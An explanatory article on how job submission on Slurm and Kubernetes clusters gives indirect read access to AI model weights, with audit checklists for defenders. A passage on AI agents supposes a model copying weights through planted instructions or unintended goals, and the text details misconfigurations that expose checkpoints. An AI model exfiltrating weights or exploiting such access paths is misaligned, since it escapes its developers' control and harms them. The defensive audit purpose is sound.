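# Training job submission as indirect read access to model weights

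## How a training job comes to read model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone who copies them and knows the much shorter description of the model's structure can run the model. Developers keep weights in files on shared storage, and they train and test models by sending programs, called jobs, to a shared cluster of machines. Most of these jobs have to open the weight files. People who are allowed to submit jobs can therefore often read the weights through a job, even if the storage system's access rules don't list them.

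A scheduler is the software that accepts jobs and assigns them to machines. Two common schedulers are Slurm, which was first used in scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which was first used to run web services. Cloud companies also sell managed training services, which hide most of the scheduling from the customer.

### Why jobs read weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than any other part of an AI system. Producing them takes computing power, data and years of algorithmic work. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a copied model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) at 2024 prices. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, added in an interview with Rodriguez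 and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the developer's monitoring doesn't cover a stolen copy, and that a thief can train away its trained refusals.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Large training runs last for weeks on thousands of processors, some of which fail, so the training program writes a checkpoint at intervals and restarts from the latest one after a crash. The checkpoint usually also holds the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that calculates how to adjust each weight. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two extra numbers for every weight, which makes a full checkpoint several times larger than the weights alone. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer state.

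A job may read a checkpoint to restart after a crash. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, has to start from that model's weights. An evaluation job loads the weights to put test questions to the model. In each case, only the job needs the weights, not the person who submits it. A researcher who submits an evaluation, for example, wants a score. RAND emphasized this distinction, arguing that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights, but conceded that many existing tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals use such access.

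Long training runs produce many checkpoints, and researchers often keep temporary copies after they stop needing them. RAND listed both among the "additional (less secure) copies" through which weights can leak, sometimes without the security team knowing the copies exist. Developers can't simply lock all of these copies away. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* acknowledges that researchers need weights on research infrastructure to train new models, which makes that infrastructure and its access credentials targets.

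### From submission to the first read

A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model sends the scheduler a request that names a program, a number of processors and the storage to attach. The scheduler identifies the sender and checks whether the rules allow that person to submit to this part of the cluster. Some organisations add admission control at this point, a check that accepts, changes or rejects a request based on its contents.

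The job also needs an identity, which is the account that storage and other services use to recognise it. Slurm normally uses the submitter's own account. Kubernetes attaches a service account, which is an account for software, and the request may specify which one. This choice is easy to overlook because a default often applies when nobody makes it.

The job then waits, for minutes or days, until machines are free. The scheduler starts the program on them, and the program requests the checkpoint from the storage system. The storage system checks the job identity against the rule on that file, volume or bucket (a named container in cloud storage) and returns the data if the rule allows it. Whoever wrote the rule decided what that identity may read, perhaps months before this job existed. The program loads the data into the machine's memory and then onto the processors. It can then do whatever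 its author wrote it to do with the data, subject to any limits on what may leave the cluster.

Different teams often decide who can read stored checkpoints and who can run jobs, and each team can act sensibly while the combined result is bad. For example, a storage team gives one service account read access to a bucket of checkpoints and counts one reader. A cluster team lets 200 people run jobs under that account and counts 200 ordinary users. Only someone who compares the two lists will see that 200 people can read the weights. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes restricting stored secrets to authorised "workloads and users", which at least requires jobs as well as people to have permission.

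### Direct and indirect read access

A person has **direct read access** to a checkpoint if a storage permission lets their own account read it, whether by name or through a group.

A person has **indirect read access** to a checkpoint if they can cause code of their choosing to run as an identity J that has storage permission to read the checkpoint.

Removing either condition closes the route through J, though there may still be a route through another identity. On Slurm, J is normally the submitter's own account, and in that case the two kinds of access are largely the same. They differ when jobs run under shared or service accounts.

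The first condition covers more than the right to submit a job. Someone also meets it if they can alter a waiting job, open a session inside a running one, or change a script or library that other people's jobs load. They can also meet it indirectly, when a job running under one identity has permission to start a second job under another.

Kinetic, a tool that runs Python functions on a Google Cloud cluster, is one example. Its *Security and Threat Model* states that the developers treat every user who can submit jobs as trusted, and that they neither restrict nor monitor what an authorised user's code does. When Kinetic creates its storage buckets, it grants access only to the cluster's service accounts. But every job on the cluster can read the shared jobs bucket, which holds the submitted functions and any passwords or keys that users chose to forward with them. One user's job can therefore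 read another user's secrets, even though the bucket's access rule need not name either user. Checkpoints stored in a bucket with the same rule would be exposed in the same way.

Ray is a framework for running Python programs across many machines. Its *Security* page warns that Ray runs whatever code it receives, without distinguishing a tuning experiment from an inspection of a storage bucket, and that it does not try to isolate jobs from one another within a cluster. Since version 2.52.0, Ray has offered optional token authentication, which helps keep out unauthorized users but does not change what an admitted developer's code can read. The maintainers tell operators whose workloads need isolation to run separate clusters.

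### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority at someone else's request. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives a "nearly true" example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system applied the compiler's permission, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

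Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, with no way to keep them apart. He also noticed that the code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when they later gave the compiler the extra permission.

Much the same is true of clusters. Permission to submit jobs may be harmless for years, then become permission to read weights when an administrator gives the shared job account access to the checkpoint bucket. A review of the scheduler's settings would not reveal the change, because nobody has altered them.

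The analogy is closest when the job gets its identity. A scheduler can start programs under many accounts. If it accepts an account name from a submitter's request without checking whether that submitter may use the account, the scheduler corresponds to Hardy's compiler and the account name corresponds to the file name given to the compiler.

The comparison with Tymshare's compiler fails once the job is running, because the submitter supplies the program itself, while Tymshare's user supplied only a file name. The compiler was the company's own and was not malicious, so the company tried to repair it by adding a system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using for each file. Hardy found this clumsy, since some programs soon needed more than two authorities. In a training job, the submitter's own code reads the weights, so there is no non-malicious program to trick or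 repair, and a submitter's program with a choice of authorities would use whichever one opened the checkpoint.

Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A job that held a token for one checkpoint could not open the others, but it could still copy that checkpoint. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal account of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks, and related it to integrity, which concerns what untrusted parties can influence. Weight theft fits this account less well because it is a failure of confidentiality.

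Hardy mentioned a related problem, the Trojan horse, in which a program abuses the authority of the person who runs it. This describes a running job better in one common case, when an honest researcher's job loads a library that someone else has tampered with. RAND describes a real case in which attackers replaced a component of pre-release versions of PyTorch, a standard library for training models, and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

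### Who might use the path

An insider doesn't need to break in to steal the weights. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs that took security most seriously. He gave the example of 50 employees with full read access, each of whom the chief executive is 98 percent sure would never steal the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds. For the 200 submitters in the example above, the chance that nobody leaks would fall below 2 percent.

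These figures illustrate how the risk of theft grows with the number of people who can read the weights. They are not a forecast, because nobody measured the 98 percent, the calculation treats each person's honesty as independent, and a thief would still have to get terabytes out of the building. Job submission matters here because the exponent is the number of people who can read the weights, and a count based on storage rules alone may be far too low.

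Someone who steals a researcher's credentials gets the researcher's access. Kinetic's developers say they do not protect against this, and that an attacker with a user's cluster or cloud credentials inherits the ability to run code. Sometimes an attacker does not need credentials. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes intruders who used the job interface of Ray clusters left open to the internet and took secrets and data from live AI workloads. In both cases, the storage system treats the intruder's job like any other.

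The newest kind of submitter is an AI agent with permission to run code on the cluster. It might seek out weights because an attacker has planted instructions in something it reads or because it is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, or it might copy them somewhere by mistake. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its research work after a security incident involving its own models and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The pause covered runs on research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for workloads that execute "model-generated or otherwise untrusted code", and has cut back standing privileges, the permissions that remain in force whether or not anyone is using them. It has since announced tighter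 control of access to weights. Treating model-generated code as untrusted, as OpenAI does, is reasonable when the job identity can open a checkpoint.

### RAND's limits on people and systems

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, from published cases and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The vectors fall into nine categories, which range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-in. None of the 38 is called job submission, but submitting a job to reach weights involves several of them, including stolen credentials, faulty configuration, neglected copies and the cooperation of insiders.

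RAND then defined five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should be able to stop. The levels are cumulative, and the requirements for access to weights change sharply between the second and third.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of RAND's demands on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of employees; a log of who read what |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Hardware security keys and full records for every sensitive interaction; control of copies |
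| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central storage locations; no direct read access, even for authorised users; caps on numbers of people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; limits on output built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use |

At SL2, RAND treats both direct access to the weights and "code that can access the weights" as sensitive interactions. A fine-tuning script that loads a checkpoint is such code, whoever submits it. But SL2 still allows the whole relevant development team access, and its threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

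SL3 addresses insider threats and limits how many people can have each kind of access to the weights. RAND would allow at most 100 people to run arbitrary code against the weights, and only where the environment strictly limits how much output can leave. At most 50 people could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. The cap of 100 applies to everyone who can submit jobs that read the weights, even if the storage rules don't list them. An ordinary training job on a networked cluster with no output limit doesn't meet SL3, whoever submits it, unless the security team has certified its code as hard to abuse.

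RAND's urgent recommendations included centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people authorised to access them. It judged that most of its urgent recommendations were feasible within about a year but not yet comprehensively in place at leading developers in 2024. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Nevo granted that labs do in some sense need hundreds of people to work with the weights. He and RAND both looked to narrower interfaces as a solution, because these let people use a model without being able to read its weights.

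In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to research know-how. They found that know-how, unlike weights, generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact, because it also exists in conversations and in people's heads. A checkpoint is a file, so the identities that may open it can be counted. Storage permissions determine which identities those are, but the people who can use them to reach the weights also include anyone the scheduler allows to run jobs under them.

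## Establishing what a Slurm job can read

Slurm normally runs a job under the submitter's account, so the job can read only the checkpoints that the submitter could already read. To check whether this is true on a particular cluster, an auditor has to trace the submitter's identity from the command line to the file system and look for places where another identity replaces it.

### From the submitter's command to the file

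Linux identifies each account by a user number (UID) and each group by a group number (GID). An account belongs to one or more groups. Every file has an owner's UID and a group's GID, with separate permissions for the owner, the group's members and everyone else. Names such as "alice" are labels that each machine looks up in a list.

Suppose a researcher with UID 1001 submits an evaluation job from a login node, the machine where users prepare their work. Slurm's controller runs on another machine and must verify that the request comes from UID 1001. By default it uses MUNGE, an authentication service for clusters. According to Arch Linux's *MUNGE(7)*, the submitting program requests a credential from the MUNGE service on its own machine. The service writes the program's UID and GID into the credential, encrypts it with a secret key and adds a code that exposes tampering. The controller's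 MUNGE service has the same key, so it can decode the credential and recover the UID and GID, which the researcher cannot choose. A credential typically expires after five minutes, and a host will not accept the same one twice.

Since version 23.11, Slurm has also had its own plugin for this purpose. SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, describes it in *Authentication Plugins*. Both methods need matching users and groups on every host. AWS Labs, which publishes sample code for Amazon's cloud, warns in a walkthrough for shared clusters that jobs can silently fail when user and group IDs differ between machines. A mismatch can also expose files. If two clusters share a file system and user ID 1001 is Alice on one and Bob on the other, Alice's jobs can read Bob's files.

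SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes how a job takes on the submitter's UID. When the job's turn comes, a background program on the compute node checks a signed credential and starts a helper, which switches to that UID before launching the job's program. The background program must run as root, the administrator account, for this switch to work. If it runs under any other account, every job on that node runs as that account, whoever submitted it.

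When the job opens a checkpoint on the shared file system, ordinary file permissions apply. If the file belongs to UID 2001 and group 3005, and only the owner and group may read it, the researcher's job can open it only if UID 1001 is in group 3005, regardless of which machines the job requested. File permissions are therefore the boundary in this design, since only root can choose the identity a Slurm job runs under. In Kubernetes, a request can name the identity its job will run under.

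Compute nodes sometimes mount storage that login nodes don't, so a user may have permission to read a checkpoint but be able to open it only through a job. An auditor should therefore test access from a compute node.

### Shared accounts, broad groups and open directories

A UID identifies an account, which several people may share. If 15 people share a team account, all 15 can read whatever the account can read, and Slurm records their jobs under one user. Sharing can happen by default. On SageMaker HyperPod, Amazon's managed service for large training clusters, every session starts under one generic account until an administrator maps people to their own accounts, even if those accounts already exist, according to AWS's *Mapping cluster users to IAM principals for access*. To detect sharing, an auditor can check which account each person's sessions opened in and look for accounts that accept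 several people's login keys.

Administrator rights are a more serious problem. Someone who has them on a node can act under any UID there, and many shared file systems accept the UIDs that the node supplies. AWS's *Creating users on a Slurm cluster on SageMaker HyperPod* describes a script that gives each user the same UID on every node. The script also adds each user to the docker group and can grant administrator rights through a tool called sudo. Docker runs programs in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. Its main service normally runs as root, so membership of the docker group usually amounts to administrator rights on that machine. On a cluster set up this way, even careful file permissions can restrict hardly any users.

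Project groups tend to grow. A group may begin with the people who train a model, then others may join because they need a dataset from the same directory, and nobody removes the people who move to other work. The checkpoint's permissions stay the same as membership changes, so the auditor needs to compare the group's current members with a separate list of people whose work requires the weights. Access control lists can give additional users and groups access to a file, and a basic permission listing doesn't show their contents, so the auditor needs to check them against the same list.

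A checkpoint is world-readable if its permissions let everyone else read it. Many Linux systems create files this way by default, so a training program can write world-readable checkpoints for months without anyone choosing to share them. A user also needs permission to pass through every directory above the file, so a closed parent directory can protect a world-readable checkpoint, but it doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere. The auditor can search shared storage for large world-readable files, then place a harmless file with the same permissions beside each one and try to open it from a job whose account belongs to no project group.

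### Launchers that submit for other people

Some organisations put a web interface or training platform in front of Slurm. Determined AI's *HPC Launcher Security Considerations* describes a launcher that receives requests from users of the Determined training platform and submits their jobs. An administrator links each platform user to a cluster account. By default, the launcher may run Slurm's commands as any user except root, though the administrator can restrict it to fewer users.

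If each platform user is linked to their own account, their jobs run under the same UID as if they had used Slurm directly. If the administrator links several people to one account, they share its access to files. The launcher can also misapply its authority, as Hardy's compiler did. If its records linked someone to the wrong account, their job would run under another person's UID even though Slurm's authentication was working correctly.

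Determined's launcher can also change the ownership of directory trees, and does so before and after a job. Anyone who controls the launcher's own account can therefore probably reach any checkpoint on storage that the launcher's machine mounts.

One sign of a launcher is a service account with permission to act as other users on a machine that submits jobs. Another is a single UID with an implausibly large share of the cluster's jobs. In either case, the auditor should obtain the table that links platform users to cluster accounts and count the people linked to each account.

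### Machine roles on cloud nodes

On a cloud cluster, a job may have an identity besides its UID. Cloud providers let customers attach a role to a virtual machine, and programs on the machine can get temporary credentials for that role from a local metadata service. When a program uses these credentials to open a storage bucket, the provider checks the role's permissions and ignores the program's UID.

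Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions* states that the security boundary of a virtual machine's identity on the Azure cloud is the machine itself, and that any code running there can request tokens. A job under UID 1001 might fail to open a checkpoint on the shared file system, then read a backup of the same checkpoint from a bucket that the machine's role can open. An audit that checks only file permissions would miss the job's access to the bucket.

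Broad roles are easy to create. Amazon's Parallel Computing Service, which runs Slurm for its customers, needs a role for each group of compute nodes. AWS suggests that customers consider adding a ready-made policy that allows reading from every bucket in S3, its storage service. With that policy, anyone who can run a job on those nodes can read every checkpoint in the customer's buckets, unless another rule, such as one on the bucket or its encryption key, denies the role access. On HyperPod, the nodes inherit the cluster's execution role. AWS Labs' *Troubleshoot IAM Permissions* advises users who need more access to have an administrator add a policy to that role, so a permission meant for one researcher would apply to everyone's jobs.

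AWS restricts these credentials on some machines. Its ParallelCluster tool builds Slurm clusters around a head node, which runs the controller. By default, only root and two administrative accounts can obtain the head node's credentials, according to AWS's *HeadNode v3*. *Imds properties for login nodes* describes the same restriction for login nodes. An auditor shouldn't assume that compute nodes are restricted too.

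Administrators can also turn off the head node's restriction. The configuration in AWS Labs' walkthrough does this and gives the head node read access to all S3 buckets. Any user who can log in to such a head node can read those buckets without submitting a job. AWS Labs warns against using the walkthrough's simple user-creation method in production.

To check for this problem, an auditor lists the role attached to each group of nodes, reads what the role's policies allow, and tests whether an ordinary job can obtain the role's credentials. Microsoft caches tokens for around 24 hours, so a change to an identity's permissions can take several hours to take effect. A test run straight after a fix can therefore mislead, and the auditor should repeat it the next day.

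### Every host that holds the shared key

Anyone who has a cluster's MUNGE key can create a valid credential for any UID. SchedMD tells administrators to put a copy of the key on the controller, the accounting database host, every compute node and every machine used to submit jobs. A cluster with 1,000 compute nodes therefore has more than 1,000 copies, and a thief with any one of them can run jobs as a user who can read the weights.

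An ordinary user might get the key through a recently reported flaw. Dunlap (2026), in *CVE-2026-25506*, reported that someone with access to a machine running MUNGE could extract key material from the service's memory and then impersonate any user. A security audit found the flaw, which affected versions 0.5 through 0.5.17. Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, fixed it in version 0.5.18 and had no indication that attackers were using it. Until a site installed the fix, its file permissions offered little protection against a skilled user with an account on any node.

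Installing the fix doesn't replace a key that someone has already copied. OSG (2026), the security team of a research computing network, advised sites to generate new keys after patching. Changing the key means stopping MUNGE across the whole cluster, which disrupts running jobs, so some sites may have put it off. An auditor should therefore ask for the date of the last key change as well as the software version. The auditor also needs a list of every host with a copy of the key, including retired login nodes and workstations once set up to submit jobs.

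Slurm's own plugin also depends on a shared key, but that key is easier to change. Since version 24.05 the plugin has accepted several keys at once, so administrators don't have to restart the whole cluster together. Slurm can also accept signed web tokens from users. SchedMD's *slurm.conf* recommends keeping the signing key only on the controller, which is safer than keeping a thousand copies. But the tokens only cover users' requests to Slurm, and Slurm's components still need a shared key to communicate with each other.

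### MIT Lincoln Laboratory's user separation

*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre keeps the users of its Slurm systems apart. Prout and colleagues argue that every user writes software, but that few are experts at it and much of their code is a first draft with no security built in. The centre considered improving the code but judged this unattainable, because it could not adapt every open-source framework and commercial program, and because university systems get a new class of students every autumn. It decided instead to make the system limit the harm that any user's code could do. Prout and colleagues also point to break-ins in May 2020 that took supercomputers in several European countries offline.

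The centre's rules on files matter most for stored checkpoints. Each user's default group contains only that user. Root owns every home directory, so users cannot give others access to their own. To share files, users need an approved project group, which staff create. Each project group has one or more data stewards, usually project leaders, who approve membership changes and are responsible for the group's contents.

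On an ordinary Linux system, a user could get around this scheme by making a file world-readable. To prevent that, the centre modified the Linux kernel to enforce a permission mask that removes access for "everyone else", even if the file's owner tries to grant it. Users also can't share a file with a group they don't belong to. A researcher who saves a checkpoint carelessly can therefore expose it to a project group, but not to the whole cluster.

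Other measures protect data while jobs are running:

- Slurm gives each compute node to one user at a time. That user's other jobs can fill any spare capacity, but nobody else's can.
- Users can log in only to compute nodes where they have a job running, and they can't see other people's processes or queued jobs. Hiding processes protected the centre from a Slurm vulnerability before its announcement in 2020.
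- A user-based firewall checks who owns the programs at both ends of a new network connection. It allows the connection if the same user owns both, or if the connecting user belongs to the listening program's main group.
- The centre clears the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) after each job, because GPUs don't do this themselves. Without this step, a job might find parts of a previous user's model in the processor's memory, whatever the permissions on the checkpoint.

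These restrictions take work to maintain. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find staff-made groups bureaucratic, but they see the process as a chance to teach users the rules for handling data. The centre has to maintain its changes to the kernel. It also wrote tools that exempt support staff from some restrictions, one of which they use to make popular datasets and AI models readable by everyone. A mistake with that tool could expose a private checkpoint to the whole cluster. Giving nodes to one user can leave processors idle, although it wastes less than reserving a node for every small job.

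Despite these measures, users can still see file names in shared temporary directories and exchange data through one type of local connection. Programs can also bypass the firewall by connecting directly over InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers. Prout and colleagues conclude that the measures greatly reduce opportunities for accidental leaks, but give no measurements.

The larger limitation for weights is that the design separates users but does not restrict what they do with files they are allowed to read. In a project group of 60, any member can run a job that copies the group's checkpoints. A cloud cluster that adopted the whole design would still need to restrict its machine roles.

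### What partitions, accounts and submission plugins restrict

Slurm's detailed rules about who may run jobs mostly control the use of machines. A partition is a named set of nodes with its own limits. An administrator can restrict it to certain Linux groups or Slurm accounts, or to jobs submitted from certain machines. Root can use any partition regardless of its group restrictions.

A Slurm account is a label for recording usage and applying limits. A job runs under the submitter's UID regardless of which team's account it is charged to. On HyperPod clusters that use a central user directory, people with no Slurm account can still log in and submit jobs, as AWS Labs notes in its guidance on tracking usage by team.

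Some of these rules also restrict less than they appear to. Slurm stores and displays limits on accounts but ignores them unless the administrator turns on enforcement. If an administrator removes someone from a Linux group, that person can keep using the group's partition until Slurm refreshes its own list of permitted users. Slurm hides partitions from people who can't use them, but SchedMD warns that this "should not be treated as a security mechanism", because users can still get information about a hidden partition by querying it.

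Submission plugins are Slurm's form of admission control. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, they run in the controller, receive the request and the submitter's UID, and can log, change or reject the request, whichever command the user submitted it with. They can also check later changes to a job. Rules that protect weights should run in these plugins. Slurm also has plugins that run on the submitter's side, and its documentation, in the copy that Debian distributes, recommends them for enforcing policy because they can read every option the user supplied. However, a request that reaches the controller by another route would avoid them.

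Neither type of plugin changes file permissions. A plugin examines a request before the job starts, and the request may not show which files the program will open. Even a plugin that caught every job that would read a checkpoint would do little to protect it if the submitter could read the same checkpoint from a login node.

Partitions do affect access to weights when their nodes differ in what they can read. Amazon's service lets each group of nodes have its own machine role, so it's possible for only one partition's nodes to have a role that can read the checkpoint bucket. Anyone allowed to use that partition can then read the bucket through a job, even if the administrator only meant to give them processor time. The scheduler's rule about who may use the partition therefore helps control access to the weights. The same is true if only one partition's nodes mount the checkpoint file system,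 although file permissions still apply there.

### Checklist for a Slurm cluster

Each check should produce a written finding, which the auditor will need for the full count of people who can reach a checkpoint.

| Check | Finding it should produce |
|---|---|
| Run a test job through every submission route and on every type of node | The UID each job ran under, and whether it was the submitter's own |
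| Compare login records with cluster accounts | Every account that more than one person uses, with their names |
| List administrator rights and docker group members on each type of node | The people whom file permissions may not restrict |
| Find all checkpoints on shared storage and examine their permissions and access control lists | The current readers of each checkpoint, and any checkpoint that everyone can read |
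| Examine each launcher's permissions and its table of users | The accounts it can act as, and the number of people behind each |
| Examine the role on each group of cloud nodes, and test it from an ordinary job | The buckets that any job on those nodes can read |
| Locate every copy of the MUNGE or Slurm key | The number of hosts, their software versions and the date of the last key change |
| Compare the storage and roles available in each partition | Any partition that provides extra access to weights, and who may use it |
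| Check whether GPU memory is clear when a new user's job starts | Any nodes where one user's weights could remain for the next |

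## Establishing what a Kubernetes job can read

Slurm normally runs a job as the user who submitted it, but on Kubernetes whoever writes the request can choose the job's identity. An auditor therefore has to find out which identities each person can choose, and then what each of those identities can read.

### Pods, namespaces and service accounts

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run on the same machine under the same service account. People usually submit a description of the work, such as a Job, rather than creating pods directly. A controller, part of the cluster's management software, then creates pods from the template in that description.

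A namespace is a named division of a cluster, often one per team or project. Each service account belongs to one namespace, and a pod can only use service accounts in its own namespace. Every namespace has an account called "default", which Kubernetes assigns to any pod whose request doesn't name another.

Role-based access control (RBAC) determines who may create these objects. A role lists actions, such as "create", and the kinds of object they apply to, such as Jobs. A binding gives the role to people, groups or service accounts, in one namespace or across the cluster. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* states that rules can only grant permissions, not deny them. A narrow binding therefore can't limit what a broader one grants, so the auditor has to find every binding. Kubernetes keeps no list of people and takes user and group names from the company's login system, so an auditor who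 finds a binding to a group has to look up its members outside Kubernetes.

### What the right to create a job includes

Kubernetes' official guidance, *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, warns that anyone who can create workloads (pods or objects that manage pods) in a namespace can implicitly reach many other resources there. They can mount its Secrets (objects that hold passwords and keys) and its storage volumes in a pod. They also gain the access of every service account in the namespace, because a pod can run as any of them. The guidance recommends separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust, since boundaries inside a namespace "should be considered weak".

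The weakness comes from how Kubernetes handles a new pod, which Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* describes. A built-in admission controller fills in "default" if the request names no service account. It then checks that the named account exists and rejects the pod if it doesn't. Unless someone has turned the feature off, it also adds a volume containing a token, a signed credential that identifies the pod as that account. None of these steps checks whether the person who wrote the request may use the account, which makes this a confused deputy problem.

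RBAC alone can't close this gap. It checks the action and the kind of object but not the contents of the request, so it can't allow a job under one service account and refuse the same job under another. It also can't limit "create" to objects with particular names, because a new object may not have a name yet. Admission control checks the contents, so a fix has to be made there or in how namespaces are divided.

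Kubernetes comes with a role called "edit", which an administrator might naturally give to researchers. The role doesn't let them change anyone's permissions, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, it does let them read Secrets and run pods as any service account in the namespace. If 40 researchers have this role in a namespace where one service account can read a checkpoint bucket, all 40 have indirect read access to the bucket. If another service account is added to the namespace later, they also get indirect access to whatever it can read.

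The "edit" role can also gain permissions over time. Software that adds a new kind of object to the cluster, such as a new type of training job, can label its own permissions so that Kubernetes merges them into "edit". A role that uses a wildcard covers new kinds of object automatically. An auditor should therefore reread the roles whenever someone installs software that adds new kinds of object.

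### From a job request to the checkpoint bucket

A service account exists inside the cluster, while checkpoints are often in cloud storage outside it. Workload identity can give the service account access to that storage. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* explains that customers of GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, can write cloud access policies that apply directly to Kubernetes workloads, so nobody has to store a key file. Amazon and Microsoft offer similar mechanisms for their own Kubernetes services.

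Suppose a researcher belongs to a company group called "research" and wants to fine-tune a model. The namespace "finetune" has a service account called "trainer". The path to the weights has six links:

1. The company's login system confirms who the researcher is and reports that they belong to "research".
2. A role binding lets that group create Jobs in "finetune", so Kubernetes accepts the request.
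3. The request names "trainer". Kubernetes checks that the account exists.
4. The job controller creates a pod, and the machine that runs it obtains tokens for "trainer". The standard token lasts an hour by default, and the machine renews it.
5. The cloud provider verifies a token from the cluster and issues cloud credentials for "trainer". It can do this because the cluster publishes the public keys for checking its tokens, a feature that Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* describes.
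6. A cloud policy gives "trainer" a role that can read the checkpoint bucket, and the program opens the checkpoint.

The researcher's own cloud account plays no part in this. In a large company, different teams usually control these links:

| Link | Team that usually controls it | What the team's own records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | Corporate IT | What the group may do on the cluster |
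| Role binding | Cluster team | What each service account can read in the cloud |
| Service account and job template | Research platform team | Everyone else who can create jobs in the namespace |
| Trust between cluster and cloud, and the cloud role | Cloud security team | Which people can run a pod as the account |
| Bucket and checkpoints | Storage team or the team training the model | How many people one authorised service account represents |

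At a small company, the same three people may control everything, but no single screen shows the whole path because the first link is in the company directory, the next three are in the cluster, and the last two are in the cloud provider's system.

A review of the cluster alone can make the most dangerous account look harmless. Whoever runs a pod as "trainer" gets its cloud role, so "trainer" doesn't need any Kubernetes permissions to read a bucket. An ordinary service account has almost no such permissions by default, and a reviewer who ranked accounts by their RBAC permissions would put "trainer" near the bottom of the list. The official warning could mislead in the same way, since it mentions only a service account's access to the Kubernetes API.

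It's easier to trace the path backwards from the bucket. The auditor first lists every identity that can read it, including those with permissions set on the whole project or organisation. For each identity that is a Kubernetes service account, the auditor finds its namespace and lists everyone who can create any kind of workload there. As on Slurm, the auditor can use a harmless test file to check whether a job from one of these people can read the bucket.

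### Cloud permissions that cover many jobs

Google Cloud's *Make IAM for GKE easier to use with Workload Identity Federation* explains that one cloud policy can cover every pod in a namespace or cluster, rather than a single service account. If a bucket's policy grants read access to the whole cluster, anyone who can run a pod there can read the bucket's checkpoints, even if jobs use separate service accounts and namespaces.

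A policy may also apply to more clusters than its author expects. Google lets customers group clusters into a fleet, and Google Cloud's *About fleet Workload Identity Federation* warns that workloads with the same identifier get the same access throughout the fleet. The identifier depends on the names of the namespace and service account. A company might protect the "finetune" namespace on its main cluster but forget a test cluster in the same fleet where any engineer can create namespaces. An engineer who created a "finetune" namespace there with a "trainer" service account would get the access intended for the main cluster. An auditor therefore has to check every cluster that shares the identity system, including those that have never run a training job.

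In some installations, a Kubernetes service account can impersonate a separate cloud service account, which Google Cloud documents as an alternative to granting the Kubernetes account access directly. The bucket's policy then names only the cloud account, and a second policy, attached to that account, specifies who may impersonate it, so the auditor has to read both policies.

Clusters without workload identity can be worse. CloudKeeper, a cloud management company, warns that any pod on such a GKE cluster can get the credentials of the machine it runs on. Machine roles on Slurm create the same problem, and an auditor can test for it the same way, from an ordinary job. If the machines' role can read the checkpoint bucket, so can any pod, whichever service account it uses.

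The "default" account needs particular attention because Kubernetes assigns it to any pod that doesn't specify another. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* recommends creating a separate service account for each workload and avoiding giving the default account any role. Separate accounts make the bucket's policy more precise and its logs easier to read, but a researcher can still name a colleague's account in a job if both accounts are in the same namespace.

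### Volumes, registries and file ownership

Many clusters keep checkpoints on a shared file system, which pods mount as a volume. An administrator usually defines the volume, and a user's pod refers to it through an object called a claim. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can mount the claims there. The storage system often can't identify the user, because the connection comes from the cluster's storage software or from the machine running the pod.

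File ownership also protects less than it does on Slurm. A pod's request can specify the UID it runs as, and many shared file systems accept that number without verifying it. A researcher whose UID on the Slurm cluster is 1001 could request a pod that runs as UID 2001, and the pod could then read user 2001's checkpoints. The strictest of Kubernetes' own security standards for pods forbids only UID 0, which is root. If a company mounts the same file system on both kinds of cluster, file permissions that work on Slurm may therefore fail on Kubernetes. The exceptions are file systems that verify users by some other means, and clusters where an admission rule fixes the UID.

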